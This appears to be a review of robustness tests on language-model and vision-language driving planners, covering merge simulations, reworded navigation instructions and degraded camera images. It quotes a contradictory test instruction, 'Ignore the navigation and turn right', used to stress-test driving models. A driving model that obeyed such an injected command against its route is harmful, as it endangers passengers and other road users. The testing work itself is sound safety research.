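On the ordinary highway, all three drivers avoided collisions about equally often, but the two language models drove 4 to 6 m/s slower than the third driver. Gemma never changed lanes and drove close to 20 m/s, the bottom of the range that earns a speed score.

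The prompt may explain part of this, because it also allowed the models to slow down when unsure, but it can't explain everything. In one printed situation, contact is 1 second away in the left and centre lanes and 4 seconds away in the right lane. The prompt specifically recommends a lane change in such a case, yet both models chose to slow down.

Slow driving also has an unrealistic advantage in this simulator. Faster cars overtake the slow car and leave it on an emptying road, where it has little to hit. On a real motorway, a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) forces the drivers behind it to brake or change lanes, and the slow car's collision-free rate doesn't measure the danger to them.

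Caution alone doesn't explain the crash rates, though. At the merge, Qwen drove more slowly than the conventional driver but crashed in 69 per cent of episodes, compared with 27 per cent for the conventional driver. The four numbers in Qwen's prompt leave out much of what a driver needs there, such as turn signals, but the conventional driver had only those four numbers too.

This bias can mislead people who test altered prompts. If a missing field or an odd phrase makes a model brake more, its collision-free rate may go up. A tester who looks only at collisions would conclude that the fault did no harm, or even helped.

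### Two copies of one model at a merge

In all of these drives, simple formulas or scripts controlled the other cars. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had a language model control both cars. They were testing whether such models behave like human drivers, so they prompted for human-like driving as well as safety.

Two cars approach a point where their lanes join, and neither has right of way. The cars can't steer, only speed up or slow down. A separate copy of the same language model controls each car. Once per second, each copy receives its own view of the scene: both speeds, the distance between the cars, the distance to the merge, a short history and its own previous plan. It returns accelerations for the next four seconds, but the simulator carries out only the first second before the next update. The researchers tested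 OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and compared them with pairs of people who had done the same task in a driving simulator.

With the full prompt, two copies of o3 never collided in 110 trials. Two copies of Gemini collided in 28 of 110 (25.5 per cent). The human collision rate was 2.8 per cent.

In trials without a collision, Gemini left an average gap of 3.84 m at the merge, almost the same as the human average of 3.85 m, while o3 left 9.28 m. A tester who compared only these gaps would have judged Gemini more human-like than o3 and missed that Gemini crashed nine times as often as people do.

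Mohammad and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time.

| Removed from the prompt | o3, trials with a collision | Gemini 2.5 Pro, trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 25.5% |
| recent history | 2.7% | 38.2% |
| the model's previous plan | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| instruction to avoid collisions | 3.6% | 30.9% |
| instruction to drive like a human | 1.8% | 14.5% |
| instruction to keep a safe distance | 0.9% | 26.4% |
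| instruction to reassess regularly | 0.9% | 27.3% |
| choice between going first and yielding | 0.9% | 38.2% |

For Gemini, the prompt's structure seems to matter more than its safety instructions. Removing the instruction to avoid collisions raised the collision rate by about 5 percentage points, while removing either the history or the step in which the model decides whether to go first raised it by about 13. Gemini crashed less often when the prompt no longer asked it to drive like a human.

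The researchers conclude that the effect of a prompt component doesn't carry over from one model to another. For instance, removing the previous plan reduced Gemini's collisions and increased o3's. The conclusion is plausible, but the collision rates are not the best support for it, because o3's rate started at zero and could not have fallen.

Chance could also account for much of the table. The paper reports 55 trials for each shortened prompt, but several of the rates, such as 0.9 per cent, are possible only with 110. Even with 110, Gemini's largest changes (from 28 collisions to 42, or to 16) are borderline, and one or two borderline results among seven prompts are unsurprising. None of o3's increases is distinguishable from zero on its own, but the gap between the two models is much too large to be due to chance.

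Both cars run the same model on mirrored views of one scene, so if the model tends to push ahead, both cars will. This makes the test hard for such a model. The 25.5 per cent therefore applies to Gemini driving against Gemini, and Gemini might do better or worse against people.

When two cars are due to reach the merge with the same gap between them, people in the faster car are less likely to go first. o3 did not clearly show this pattern, and Gemini showed the opposite. This difference from human behaviour may have to do with how the models process numbers. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that a text description may be a poor basis for weighing distance and speed together, though they leave other explanations open.

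### Sensor noise during a live drive

The planners in these tests had accurate information, except in Qwen's ten episodes with searched prompts. Those prompts could hide sensor fields or add noise, but they could also change the style, order and examples, so these episodes can't isolate the effect of noise on a moving car.

No published test seems to isolate the effect of changing only the prompt during live driving for a planner that reads text at every decision. Li and colleagues gave LMDrive scene descriptions with false distances and missing road users during live driving, but that model could also see the road through its cameras and lidar.

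Newer designs make such a test harder to interpret because they call the language model less often. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that stores driving rules and calls the language model only when no rule fits the situation. A separate program predicts the result of each proposed action and rejects unsafe ones. If noise caused such a car to crash, the fault might lie entirely in the rules or the prediction program.

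A clean experiment could easily use Jia and Li's 100 paired episodes, giving the planner the true description in one run and a noisy one in the other. The tester could also compare noise that is drawn afresh for every decision with an error that stays the same for the whole drive. The constant error is closer to a misaligned sensor and is likely to be worse, because with fresh noise the planner may get an accurate reading a second later and still be able to correct a mistake.

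### Do newer or larger models crash less?

Most of the models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026. No published closed-loop test appears to reword or corrupt the scene text for a large model released in 2026, so there is only indirect evidence on whether such models are less sensitive to these changes.

Larger models seem to have a higher baseline success rate. When Jia and Li replaced GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.3 70B, every version of the planner completed at least 90 per cent of the merges without a collision, though each was tested in only ten episodes. In another task, in which the car ahead repeatedly stops and starts, GPT-4o-mini without memory succeeded in 45 per cent of episodes and Llama succeeded in all 20.

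But adding the graph memory to Llama's prompt reduced its success rate in that task from 100 to 60 per cent, and irrelevant filler also reduced it. A model that drives well with a clean prompt can evidently drive worse when someone adds text it doesn't need. The gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also shows that a recent model isn't safe by default.

The prompt's contents may matter more than the choice of model. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested merges in which each decision-maker received either a plain description of the scene or predictions of what each action would lead to. GPT-4o-mini collided in 33.7 per cent of its drives when reasoning over a plain description, and in 2.2 per cent when given predictions. The two figures come from partly different scenes, but that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference.

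GPT-6-luna, a model from 2026, also received predictions and rarely collided (1.6 per cent at most, according to the interval given). Since GPT-4o-mini did nearly as well with the same help, this result is weak evidence of how GPT-6-luna would drive from a plain description. GPT-6-luna was also slow, taking 2.2 seconds per decision, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 55 metres.

*AgentDrive* (2026) tested many models outside the simulator, asking them questions about driving situations instead of letting them drive. GPT-5 Chat scored 81.0 per cent, but GPT-4.1 Mini (77.5) scored slightly higher than the full-sized GPT-4.1 (75.5), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 51.0. Sonnet's score includes 95 per cent in one category and zero in two others. This pattern may come from how the test processes the answers rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge.

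*DrivingBench* (2026) put four current models in control of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked out with cones. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, in 5 minutes 22 seconds. The best attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol covered 45, 11 and 6 per cent of it. Astra and Sol ran in the same software, so the difference between their results is more likely to reflect the models themselves. The course tested steering from camera images, without traffic. Every attempt used the same prompt, so the test does not show whether Astra would still finish if the instructions were reworded.

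## Driving tests with reworded navigation instructions

Wording can also affect driving models that work directly from sensor data, because they receive text directions from a passenger or navigation program. In April 2026, Hamid and colleagues tested how much it affects two such models, LMDrive and BEVDriver. Their framework, ICR-Drive, runs each model on the same routes in the CARLA simulator, with the same map, weather, traffic density and random seed, and changes only the instructions.

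### Language as a command

Unlike the text-reading planners, LMDrive and BEVDriver detect other cars with cameras and lidar, and use text only for directions. A badly worded instruction can make them take the wrong road, but they can still detect the car ahead.

*LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model the output of four cameras and one lidar. A vision network compresses the sensor data from each moment into a few tokens, which the language model receives together with an instruction such as "Turn left at the next T-junction". The language model predicts the positions the car should reach next and whether the car has finished the instruction. Conventional controllers then steer, accelerate and brake to reach those positions. *BEVDriver* (Winter, Azer and Flohr, 2025) keeps this general design. The main difference is that its language model plans from a fused bird's-eye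 view of the scene alone, without the draft path that LMDrive's vision network provides.

Both models drive on LangAuto, a set of CARLA routes that Shao and colleagues built. The software issues a new instruction whenever the car reaches the next part of the route. The short routes average 122 m and 5 navigation instructions, and the long routes average 636 m and 20 instructions. A model that misreads one instruction in twenty would therefore usually complete a short route but often fail a long one.

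### Four ways to change an instruction

Hamid and colleagues wrote templates for four families of changes and generated eight variants per family for each route. The table shows one example from each family, all based on the instruction "Proceed ahead and make a left turn."

| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| paraphrase | the wording | "Just up ahead, take a left." |
| typing noise | capitals, punctuation and spelling | "turm left at the junciton." |
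| ambiguity | a detail such as the direction or distance disappears | "Make a turn up ahead." |
| contradiction | the goal | "Ignore the navigation and turn right." |

Only the first two families keep the instruction's full meaning. Hamid and colleagues also count ambiguity as preserving the goal, but "Make a turn up ahead" omits the direction of the turn. A model that guesses between left and right at three such junctions would complete only one route in eight. A drop in its score would mainly reflect the missing direction, a gap similar to the missing speeds in the highway tests.

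The typing-noise example also contains "at the junction", which is not in the original, so this family includes some paraphrase as well as misspellings.

LMDrive should be familiar with paraphrases. Shao and colleagues trained it on 56 types of instruction and had ChatGPT write eight phrasings of each. Their published lists include the paraphrase in the table, as an example of an instruction that is misleading on a road without a junction. Unfamiliar wording is therefore an unlikely reason for LMDrive to fail on that paraphrase.

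### Results on short routes

The table shows how much each change affected the driving score. To check that the results didn't depend on their templates, Hamid and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a second set of instructions for the same four families.

| Short routes | LMDrive, templates | LMDrive, GPT-4o | BEVDriver, templates | BEVDriver, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original instructions (score) | 70.40 | 70.40 | 70.20 | 70.20 |
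| paraphrase | −14.94 | −17.36 | −8.98 | −8.89 |
| typing noise | −14.37 | −15.19 | −0.53 | −1.96 |
| ambiguity | −15.18 | −33.77 | −9.76 | −9.62 |

The two sets gave very similar results for paraphrase and typing noise. LMDrive lost about 14 to 17 points under both, while BEVDriver lost about 9 under paraphrase and almost nothing under typing noise. LMDrive's result for ambiguous instructions depended heavily on who wrote them.

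### Long routes, where rewording sometimes helped

| Long routes | LMDrive, templates | LMDrive, GPT-4o | BEVDriver, templates | BEVDriver, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original instructions (score) | 35.63 | 35.63 | 48.90 | 48.90 |
| paraphrase | +5.11 | +7.98 | −5.59 | −7.65 |
| typing noise | +9.44 | −5.04 | −6.12 | −2.72 |
| ambiguity | −7.10 | −6.12 | −17.65 | −14.57 |

BEVDriver did worse with every change to the instructions, but LMDrive did better with paraphrased instructions and, in the template set, with misspelled ones. Hamid and colleagues take these gains as further evidence that LMDrive is unstable. They suggest that on hard routes, where the original instructions often fail, a different phrasing occasionally leads to a better path by chance.

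The oddest result in the study is that one set of typing errors raised LMDrive's score by 9.44 points while the other lowered it by 5.04. Either the score depends heavily on the exact errors or something else changed between the two sets of runs, so neither figure is a good estimate of the general effect of typing errors.

### Wording or chance?

CARLA runs with the same seed can differ. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times with the same seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that the paths of simulated cars and pedestrians could deviate from their average by up to 59 cm across repeated runs. The deviation stayed within 1 cm only when the computer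 was at most 75 per cent busy and the run stopped at the first collision. A computer that runs both CARLA and a large language model may well be more than 75 per cent busy.

Averaging over many routes removes only some of this randomness. Shao and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times, and the best version of LMDrive scored 66.5 ± 3.6 on the short routes and 36.2 ± 2.3 on the long ones. If the ± values are standard deviations, a single baseline run has a margin of error of about 7 points on short routes and 4.5 on long ones. Hamid and colleagues report a single, unrepeated baseline for each model and route length, without confidence intervals.

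By this rough standard, chance in the baseline could easily account for BEVDriver's loss of 0.53 points under typing noise, and LMDrive's gain of 5.11 on long routes is borderline. LMDrive's loss of 14.94 on short routes and its gain of 9.44 on long ones are unlikely to be due to chance. The 14.5-point gap between the two sets of typing errors is also unlikely to be due to chance, and it doesn't depend on the baseline. The reversal therefore probably reflects real sensitivity to wording, unless the researchers' set-up changed between the two sets. The margins are uncertain because they are based on three runs from another laboratory.

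LMDrive's baseline score on short routes may have been too high by luck, which would exaggerate all of its losses there. The model scored between 53 and 56 on five of the six sets of paraphrased, misspelled and ambiguous instructions, although the changes were quite different. Only its score of 70.40 with the original instructions stands apart, so that test needed repeating.

How suspicious that is depends on which language model LMDrive used. Hamid and colleagues mention Vicuna-7B as an example. In Shao and colleagues' tests with ordinary instructions, LMDrive with Vicuna averaged only 55.5 on short routes (59.0 with a later version of Vicuna). If Hamid and colleagues used Vicuna, their baseline may have been high by chance and rewording may have done little harm. If they used LLaVA, the strongest model Shao and colleagues tried, with an average of 66.5, rewording would account for most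 of the loss.

BEVDriver's baselines probably come from the earlier paper by Winter and colleagues. The driving scores (70.20 and 48.90) and route completions (81.30 and 59.70 per cent) all equal the averages published there to one decimal place, and four new measurements would be very unlikely to match those exactly. If the baselines were reused, part of BEVDriver's loss with paraphrased instructions could come from differences in hardware, settings or model version. Version alone can matter as much as paraphrasing did, since an earlier checkpoint of BEVDriver scored 7.3 points higher on the short routes and 9.3 points lower on the long ones.

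A better test would also run the original instructions eight times and compare the two sets of runs. It would need to treat each route as one unit when calculating confidence intervals, because repeated runs on the same route resemble each other. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) applies this principle to recorded drives. It compares 5,012 predicted paths with and without the passenger's instruction, and calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the 135 instructions rather than individual moments.

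### When the instruction contradicts the route

Contradictory instructions need separate treatment because they change what the car should do. On short routes, LMDrive lost 33.64 points with the template versions and 27.41 with GPT-4o's, while BEVDriver lost 32.50 and 12.78. On long routes, LMDrive lost 4.40 points with the template versions and 7.87 with GPT-4o's, while BEVDriver lost 14.25 and 20.05.

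The score is still based on the original route, so a car that obeys a contradictory instruction to "turn right" fails even if it drives perfectly. A car that rejects the instruction may also fail, because the contradictory text seems to replace the original instruction and the car has to guess the route. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model obeyed a bad command or rejected it and then got lost.

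LMDrive is trained to refuse some instructions. Its training data includes impossible ones, such as a lane change on a single-lane road, and marks them as completed after about a second so that the model learns to drop them. Such instructions appear in LangAuto about 5 per cent of the time and last for one or two seconds. In ICR-Drive, the contradictions concern turns that may be possible, so the road layout gives the model no reason to refuse them.

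The contradictions are more useful as a check that the models respond to the text at all. A model that ignored its instructions would be robust to paraphrase, but its performance wouldn't drop under contradiction either. LMDrive's large drop on short routes suggests it responds to instructions there. Its drop of 4.40 on long routes is within the margin of error, so the check is inconclusive for those.

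### Why a failing car can get a better infraction score

On the long routes, paraphrasing cut BEVDriver's route completion from 59.70 to 45.23 per cent but raised its infraction score from 0.820 to 0.957. GPT-4o's ambiguous instructions cut completion further, to 35.13 per cent, and raised the infraction score to 0.985. By that score alone, BEVDriver seems to drive more safely when its instructions are reworded.

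The way CARLA calculates the score explains this. *SimLingo* (2025), a paper on another driving model, explains that the score starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor with every infraction. It counts infractions per route, not per kilometre, which favours a car that leaves the route early.

The driving score can also reward an early stop. Suppose a car commits one infraction every 100 m and each one multiplies its score by 0.7 (invented figures). After *x* metres of a 636 m route, its driving score is

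*D* = 100 × (*x* / 636) × 0.7^(*x*/100).

This is highest at 280 m, where *D* is about 16. If the car drives to the end, *D* falls to about 10. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes the same effect, especially on long routes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes how CARLA's public leaderboard later changed its penalty formula to encourage cars to finish their routes.

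The shorter distance explains only part of BEVDriver's improvement. At a constant rate of infractions per metre, a drop in completion from 59.70 to 45.23 per cent would raise the infraction score from 0.820 to about 0.86, but the score rose to 0.957. The remaining difference could arise because BEVDriver left the routes before their hardest parts, or because the baseline came from a different set-up.

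Hamid and colleagues call the infraction score a poor proxy for robustness to wording and recommend route completion and the worst drop in driving score instead. Those measures can detect that a car got lost, but not whether it endangered anyone.

### Wrong turns, stalling and crashes

When a car fails to finish a route, ICR-Drive records a route deviation if the car left the route and a timeout if it stopped making progress. Ambiguous instructions mostly led to deviations, which is consistent with the car choosing a direction without clear guidance. Contradictory instructions led to deviations even more strongly. Typing noise led to more timeouts, as if the car hesitated. On long routes, paraphrasing and typing noise also made wrong turns a smaller share of LMDrive's failures, which may be why it completed more of each route.

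The danger of either failure depends on how it happens. A car that smoothly takes the wrong exit inconveniences its passenger, while one that swerves at the last moment may hit somebody. CARLA ends the run in both cases once the car is more than 30 m off its route. Stopping after an unclear instruction may be right on a quiet street, but it is dangerous in the middle of a junction.

The driving score is a poor guide to safety here because it can be higher for a collision than for a safe stop. Bulat and colleagues blocked a road with two parked cars and tested whether driving models would stop. SimLingo drove into the parked cars in all 12 runs on the blocked road, and its driving score averaged 52.2. Two other models stopped every time and averaged 40.6 and 39.1. Another model that never stopped averaged 36.1, however, which was lower than both models that stopped.

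ICR-Drive does not report the number of crashes. The closest evidence is LMDrive's infraction score on short routes, which fell from 0.935 to 0.846 when GPT-4o paraphrased the instructions and to 0.841 when it added typing errors. Because the car also covered less distance, the drop suggests more infractions per metre, but the score includes red-light and other violations as well as crashes. Template paraphrases left the score at 0.934, and 0.846 is close to the 0.85 that Shao and colleagues measured with ordinary instructions. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that changed instructions leave routes unfinished, but very little evidence that rewording causes crashes.

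Text can affect how often cars driven by these models crash. When Shao and colleagues gave LMDrive warnings such as "Please watch out for the pedestrians up ahead", collisions with vehicles fell from 0.33 to 0.17 per kilometre. The warnings gave the model new information, so this was not a test of rewording. But ICR-Drive could likewise have reported collisions per kilometre, which, unlike the infraction score, does not favour cars that stop early.

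### Other tests of reworded commands

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested equivalent wordings without using the driving score. It used 64 CARLA situations in which a car could safely do either of two things, such as turn left or go straight on. Each model was asked for each action in three wordings, with one run per wording, for a total of 384 runs. A program checked whether the car carried out the request.

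Most runs failed. LMDrive succeeded in 12.2 per cent of its runs, Alpamayo 1.5 (a driving model from NVIDIA) in 8.1 per cent and SimLingo in 7.8 per cent. SimLingo's result changed with the wording for only 9 of the 128 requests, but mainly because it failed 113 of them in all three wordings. Of the 15 requests that it carried out at least once, only 6 worked in all three. Alpamayo's result changed for 75 per cent of the requests that it carried out at least once. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each wording had only one run.

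LMDrive was much more consistent across wordings. It carried out 14 requests in all three wordings, which accounts for 42 of its 47 successful runs, so at most five other requests worked in only some. This consistency seems to conflict with LMDrive's large losses in ICR-Drive, but much of it may come from ignoring the text. LMDrive never carried out both requests in the same situation with equivalent wordings, and a car that goes straight whatever the passenger asks will succeed at "go straight" in every wording.

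Other tests also suggest that driving models make little use of instructions. In one part of Language2Drive, four models predicted paths from recorded driving scenes. When the instruction changed to an opposite one, their paths moved by only 0.18 to 0.36 m on average, while the reference paths for the two instructions were 3.96 m apart.

*doPlan* (Roy, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same recorded moments with no instruction, the correct instruction, one from an unrelated drive, or one that asked for something different. The researchers measured how far each predicted path was from the human driver's. Alpamayo 2.0 was off by 1.45 m without an instruction, 1.83 m with the correct one and 1.82 m with an unrelated one. The presence of text changed its path more than the meaning did, much as irrelevant filler changed GPT-4o-mini's driving at the merge. The test may understate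 how well the models understand instructions, because it covers only the next five seconds. When the researchers could match an instruction to a later manoeuvre, the first match came within those five seconds in only 9.8 per cent of cases.

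## Camera-based driving models with degraded sensors or damaged prompts

When a planner receives sensor readings as numbers in text, a tester who corrupts them knows exactly which facts have changed. Hiding the speed field, for example, removes every speed and nothing else. The effect of fog on a camera image is harder to describe. Fog may hide a distant lorry, leave a nearby cyclist clear and make the lane markings faint, and nobody has a list of which facts remain visible. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, presents the same difficulty because rain and fog remove some of its points and add false ones.

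This makes an unchanged answer ambiguous, because the model may have found what it needed in the damaged image or may not have used the image at all. A wrong answer is also ambiguous when a model takes in sensor data directly. One network then handles both perception and planning, so a tester can't easily tell whether the model missed the car ahead or detected it and chose a bad action.

### Answers to questions about a black image

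*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, on DriveBench, a set of questions about driving scenes. DriveBench has 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption, and a fully black image. The corruptions include bad weather and light, dirt on the lens, crashed cameras, blur and transmission errors. The black image is a simple check that leaves the model with only the text of the question.

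DriveBench contains 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions, but these totals count much of the same material more than once. Each corruption's score is an average over 1,261 questions. The questions come from DriveLM, which adds questions and answers to nuScenes, a dataset of real drives in Boston and Singapore. They cover four tasks: what a road user is doing (perception), what it will do next (prediction), what the ego vehicle should do (planning), and how the ego vehicle will steer and change speed (behaviour).

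GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers of 12 models from 0 to 100, using a scoring guide that also rewarded good explanations. Each cell in the table gives the score with clean images, the average score over the 15 corruptions, and the score without an image.

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
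| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29.0 / 27.9 / 35.2 | 37.9 / 39.6 / 37.8 | 57.0 / 54.8 / 41.7 | 49.1 / 47.7 / 54.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24.2 / 19.6 / 13.9 | 35.1 / 35.9 / 28.4 | 45.3 / 44.4 / 27.6 | 48.2 / 39.4 / 11.9 |
| DriveLM (trained for driving) | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |
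| Dolphins (trained for driving) | 9.6 / 10.8 / 11.0 | 32.7 / 29.9 / 40.0 | 52.9 / 53.8 / 61.0 | 8.8 / 8.3 / 11.9 |
| people | 47.7 / 38.3 / – | – | – | 69.5 / 54.1 / – |

Corruption hardly affected the models. Of the 48 combinations of model and task, only five lost more than 5 points. People, who answered only the multiple-choice questions, lost 9 points in perception and 15 in behaviour, so the damage did remove useful information. (Their perception score is low because they gave no explanations. They chose the right option 93.3 per cent of the time.)

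The results with black images suggest why the models' scores were so steady. Without seeing the scene, GPT-4o kept about 96 per cent of its clean-image score in prediction and planning, and its behaviour score rose. A planning answer such as "keep a safe distance and watch for pedestrians" suits almost any street, and a grader that rewards fluent explanations will give it points.

Xie and colleagues report that scores with and without images tend to be similar across tasks and models. In 23 of their 48 combinations, however, the score fell by more than 5 points without an image, and Qwen2-VL 72B's prediction score fell from 49.4 to 5.6. These drops show some dependence on the image, which makes GPT-4o an extreme case.

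A low score without an image may be a good sign, because the safest reply to a black image is that the camera shows nothing, and that reply doesn't match the expected answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which doesn't count the quality of the explanation, is consistent with this.

| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, no image | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
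| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| random guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% |

Without an image, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored well below the guessing rate in perception. Guessing would usually score higher, so these models may often have declined to choose an answer.

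In the behaviour columns, the models scored between 23.0 and 36.5 per cent even with clean images, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, whereas people scored 69.5 per cent. Accuracy this low had little room to fall when the image was removed, so even a model that can't do the task would look robust. The accuracies also come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per task and a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. These columns therefore provide little evidence about robustness.

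The wording of the questions helps explain why models scored better than chance on perception without an image. Each question names the camera and gives the object's position in the picture, and Xie and colleagues found that models could use these clues to guess how the object was moving. For instance, a car in the middle of the front camera's image is probably going ahead.

### How one common answer hides the problem

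Clues in the question help most when one answer is far more common than the others. In the original DriveLM questions about the ego vehicle's behaviour, the correct answer is "going straight" about 78.6 per cent of the time. A program that ignored the images and always gave that answer would score higher than a model that used the images and was right 75 per cent of the time.

Training makes this worse, because a model trained on such data gets most of its reward for repeating the common answer. Tests on damaged images then give misleadingly good results, because a model that always answers "going straight" is right just as often in thick fog as in sunshine.

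Xie and colleagues resampled the DriveLM questions to balance the answers, so the 78.6 per cent figure applies to DriveLM and not to DriveBench, though some imbalance may remain. They found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every corruption, whatever the image showed. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 50.0 per cent on perception both with and without images. If it gave that answer throughout, "going ahead" is correct for half of the perception questions, even though there are three options.

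They also preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, to remove questions that no model could reasonably answer. This is sensible but gives GPT-4o an advantage over the other models.

Overall accuracy on a yes/no test can also hide a bias towards one answer. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* tested six open models on 26,788 yes/no questions about 520 images. In bad-weather scenes, PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B had the same overall accuracy, 66.7 per cent. PaliGemma was right on 67.8 per cent of the questions when the correct answer was yes and 65.8 per cent when it was no. SmolVLM was right on 43.8 and 85.8 per cent, because it tended to answer no. This bias makes SmolVLM much more dangerous than PaliGemma if the question is whether the driver should slow down. The models also made confident driving decisions when they received a blank input instead of the image.

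Extra text can also make a system look robust to bad images. Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* that their competition entry kept 96 per cent accuracy under severe visual corruption. But its prompt included the dataset's own annotations, which listed nearby objects, their distances and whether they were moving, so the model hardly needed the camera images. A car in real fog would have to produce that list from its own degraded sensors.

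### Do models admit that the image is bad?

A model that detects the damage could request help or drive more cautiously. Xie and colleagues tested this by mentioning the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". Mentioning it usually lowered accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points on dark images and 14 on badly compressed ones, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 on average.

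The lower accuracy is partly an improvement, because some of the lost points came from honest replies that the image was too damaged to tell how an object was moving. When the question didn't mention the damage, the same models answered confidently about the same images. A driver can't rely on such replies, because someone or something would first have to detect the fault and tell the model about it.

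A phrase such as "given the camera crash" could also have lowered accuracy by making the model distrust an image that still shows enough to answer the question. To separate the two effects, a tester could mention snow in questions about clean images and count how often the model wrongly declines to answer.

### Newer models and questions that need the image

Most of the models in DriveBench date from 2023 and 2024. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models, most of them newer, with glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. The effect of these conditions depended strongly on which of several question sets was used.

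On DrivingVQA, which takes its questions from French driving theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. The questions test knowledge of the rules as well as understanding of a picture, so a model can sometimes rule out an option without relying on details in the picture.

Questions in NuScenes-QA-mini require details that only the image can provide, such as how many cars there are and where they are. Glare considerably worsened performance on these questions.

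| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Covered lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| DriveFusionQA 4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points under glare on these questions and gained 0.6 on the theory questions, so how robust VLMs seem to bad images depends on the questions asked. The results also suggest that newer models do use the image when they can't answer without it. The exception is DriveFusionQA, a model trained specifically for driving questions. It did slightly better with every kind of damage, which is hard to explain if it depended heavily on the image.

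Mammen and colleagues did not include a run without images. Such a run would show how much of each clean score came from the image in the first place. (They also measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, which is a question about warning signs.)

They took their method for damaging images from the Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB), which Zheng, Xie and colleagues published in 2026. USB covers roads and situations without the usual orderly structure and applies 20 perturbations of light, weather, visibility and sensor reliability. It scores the accuracy of the driving decision separately from the quality of the reasoning, because a combined score can reward a good explanation of a bad decision. According to Mammen and colleagues, USB's results match DriveBench's finding that models can still give plausible answers when the visual input is degraded.

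### Damaged cameras and lidar in path prediction

A test that requires a path is harder to pass with general advice than one that requires an answer in words. In RoboDriveBench, the test by Liao and colleagues, each system must predict the ego vehicle's positions over the next three seconds of a nuScenes recording. The test applies six kinds of sensor damage (darkness, excessive brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur), each at three levels of severity, and five kinds of damage to the prompt.

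Liao and colleagues report testing 5,689 frames for each of the 11 kinds of damage, for a total of 64,559 predictions. But 11 × 5,689 is 62,579, while 11 × 5,869 is exactly 64,559, so two digits in the frame count are probably swapped. The scores that depend on the number of frames also fit 5,869.

The table shows the collision rate for each kind of sensor damage, averaged over the three levels. The second column gives the average L2 error (the distance from the human driver's path), first on clean input and then averaged over all six kinds of damage.

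| System | L2 error | Clean | Dark | Bright | Snow | Fog | Rain | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no language model) | 0.66 → 0.94 m | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.52% | 0.69% | 0.56% | 0.59% | 1.18% |
| VAD (no language model) | 0.72 → 0.86 m | 0.22% | 0.45% | 0.32% | 0.89% | 0.30% | 0.53% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 → 0.81 m | 0.29% | 0.50% | 0.45% | 0.49% | 0.44% | 0.46% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 → 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.53% | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.54% |
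| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 → 0.56 m | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.26% | 0.21% | 0.29% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
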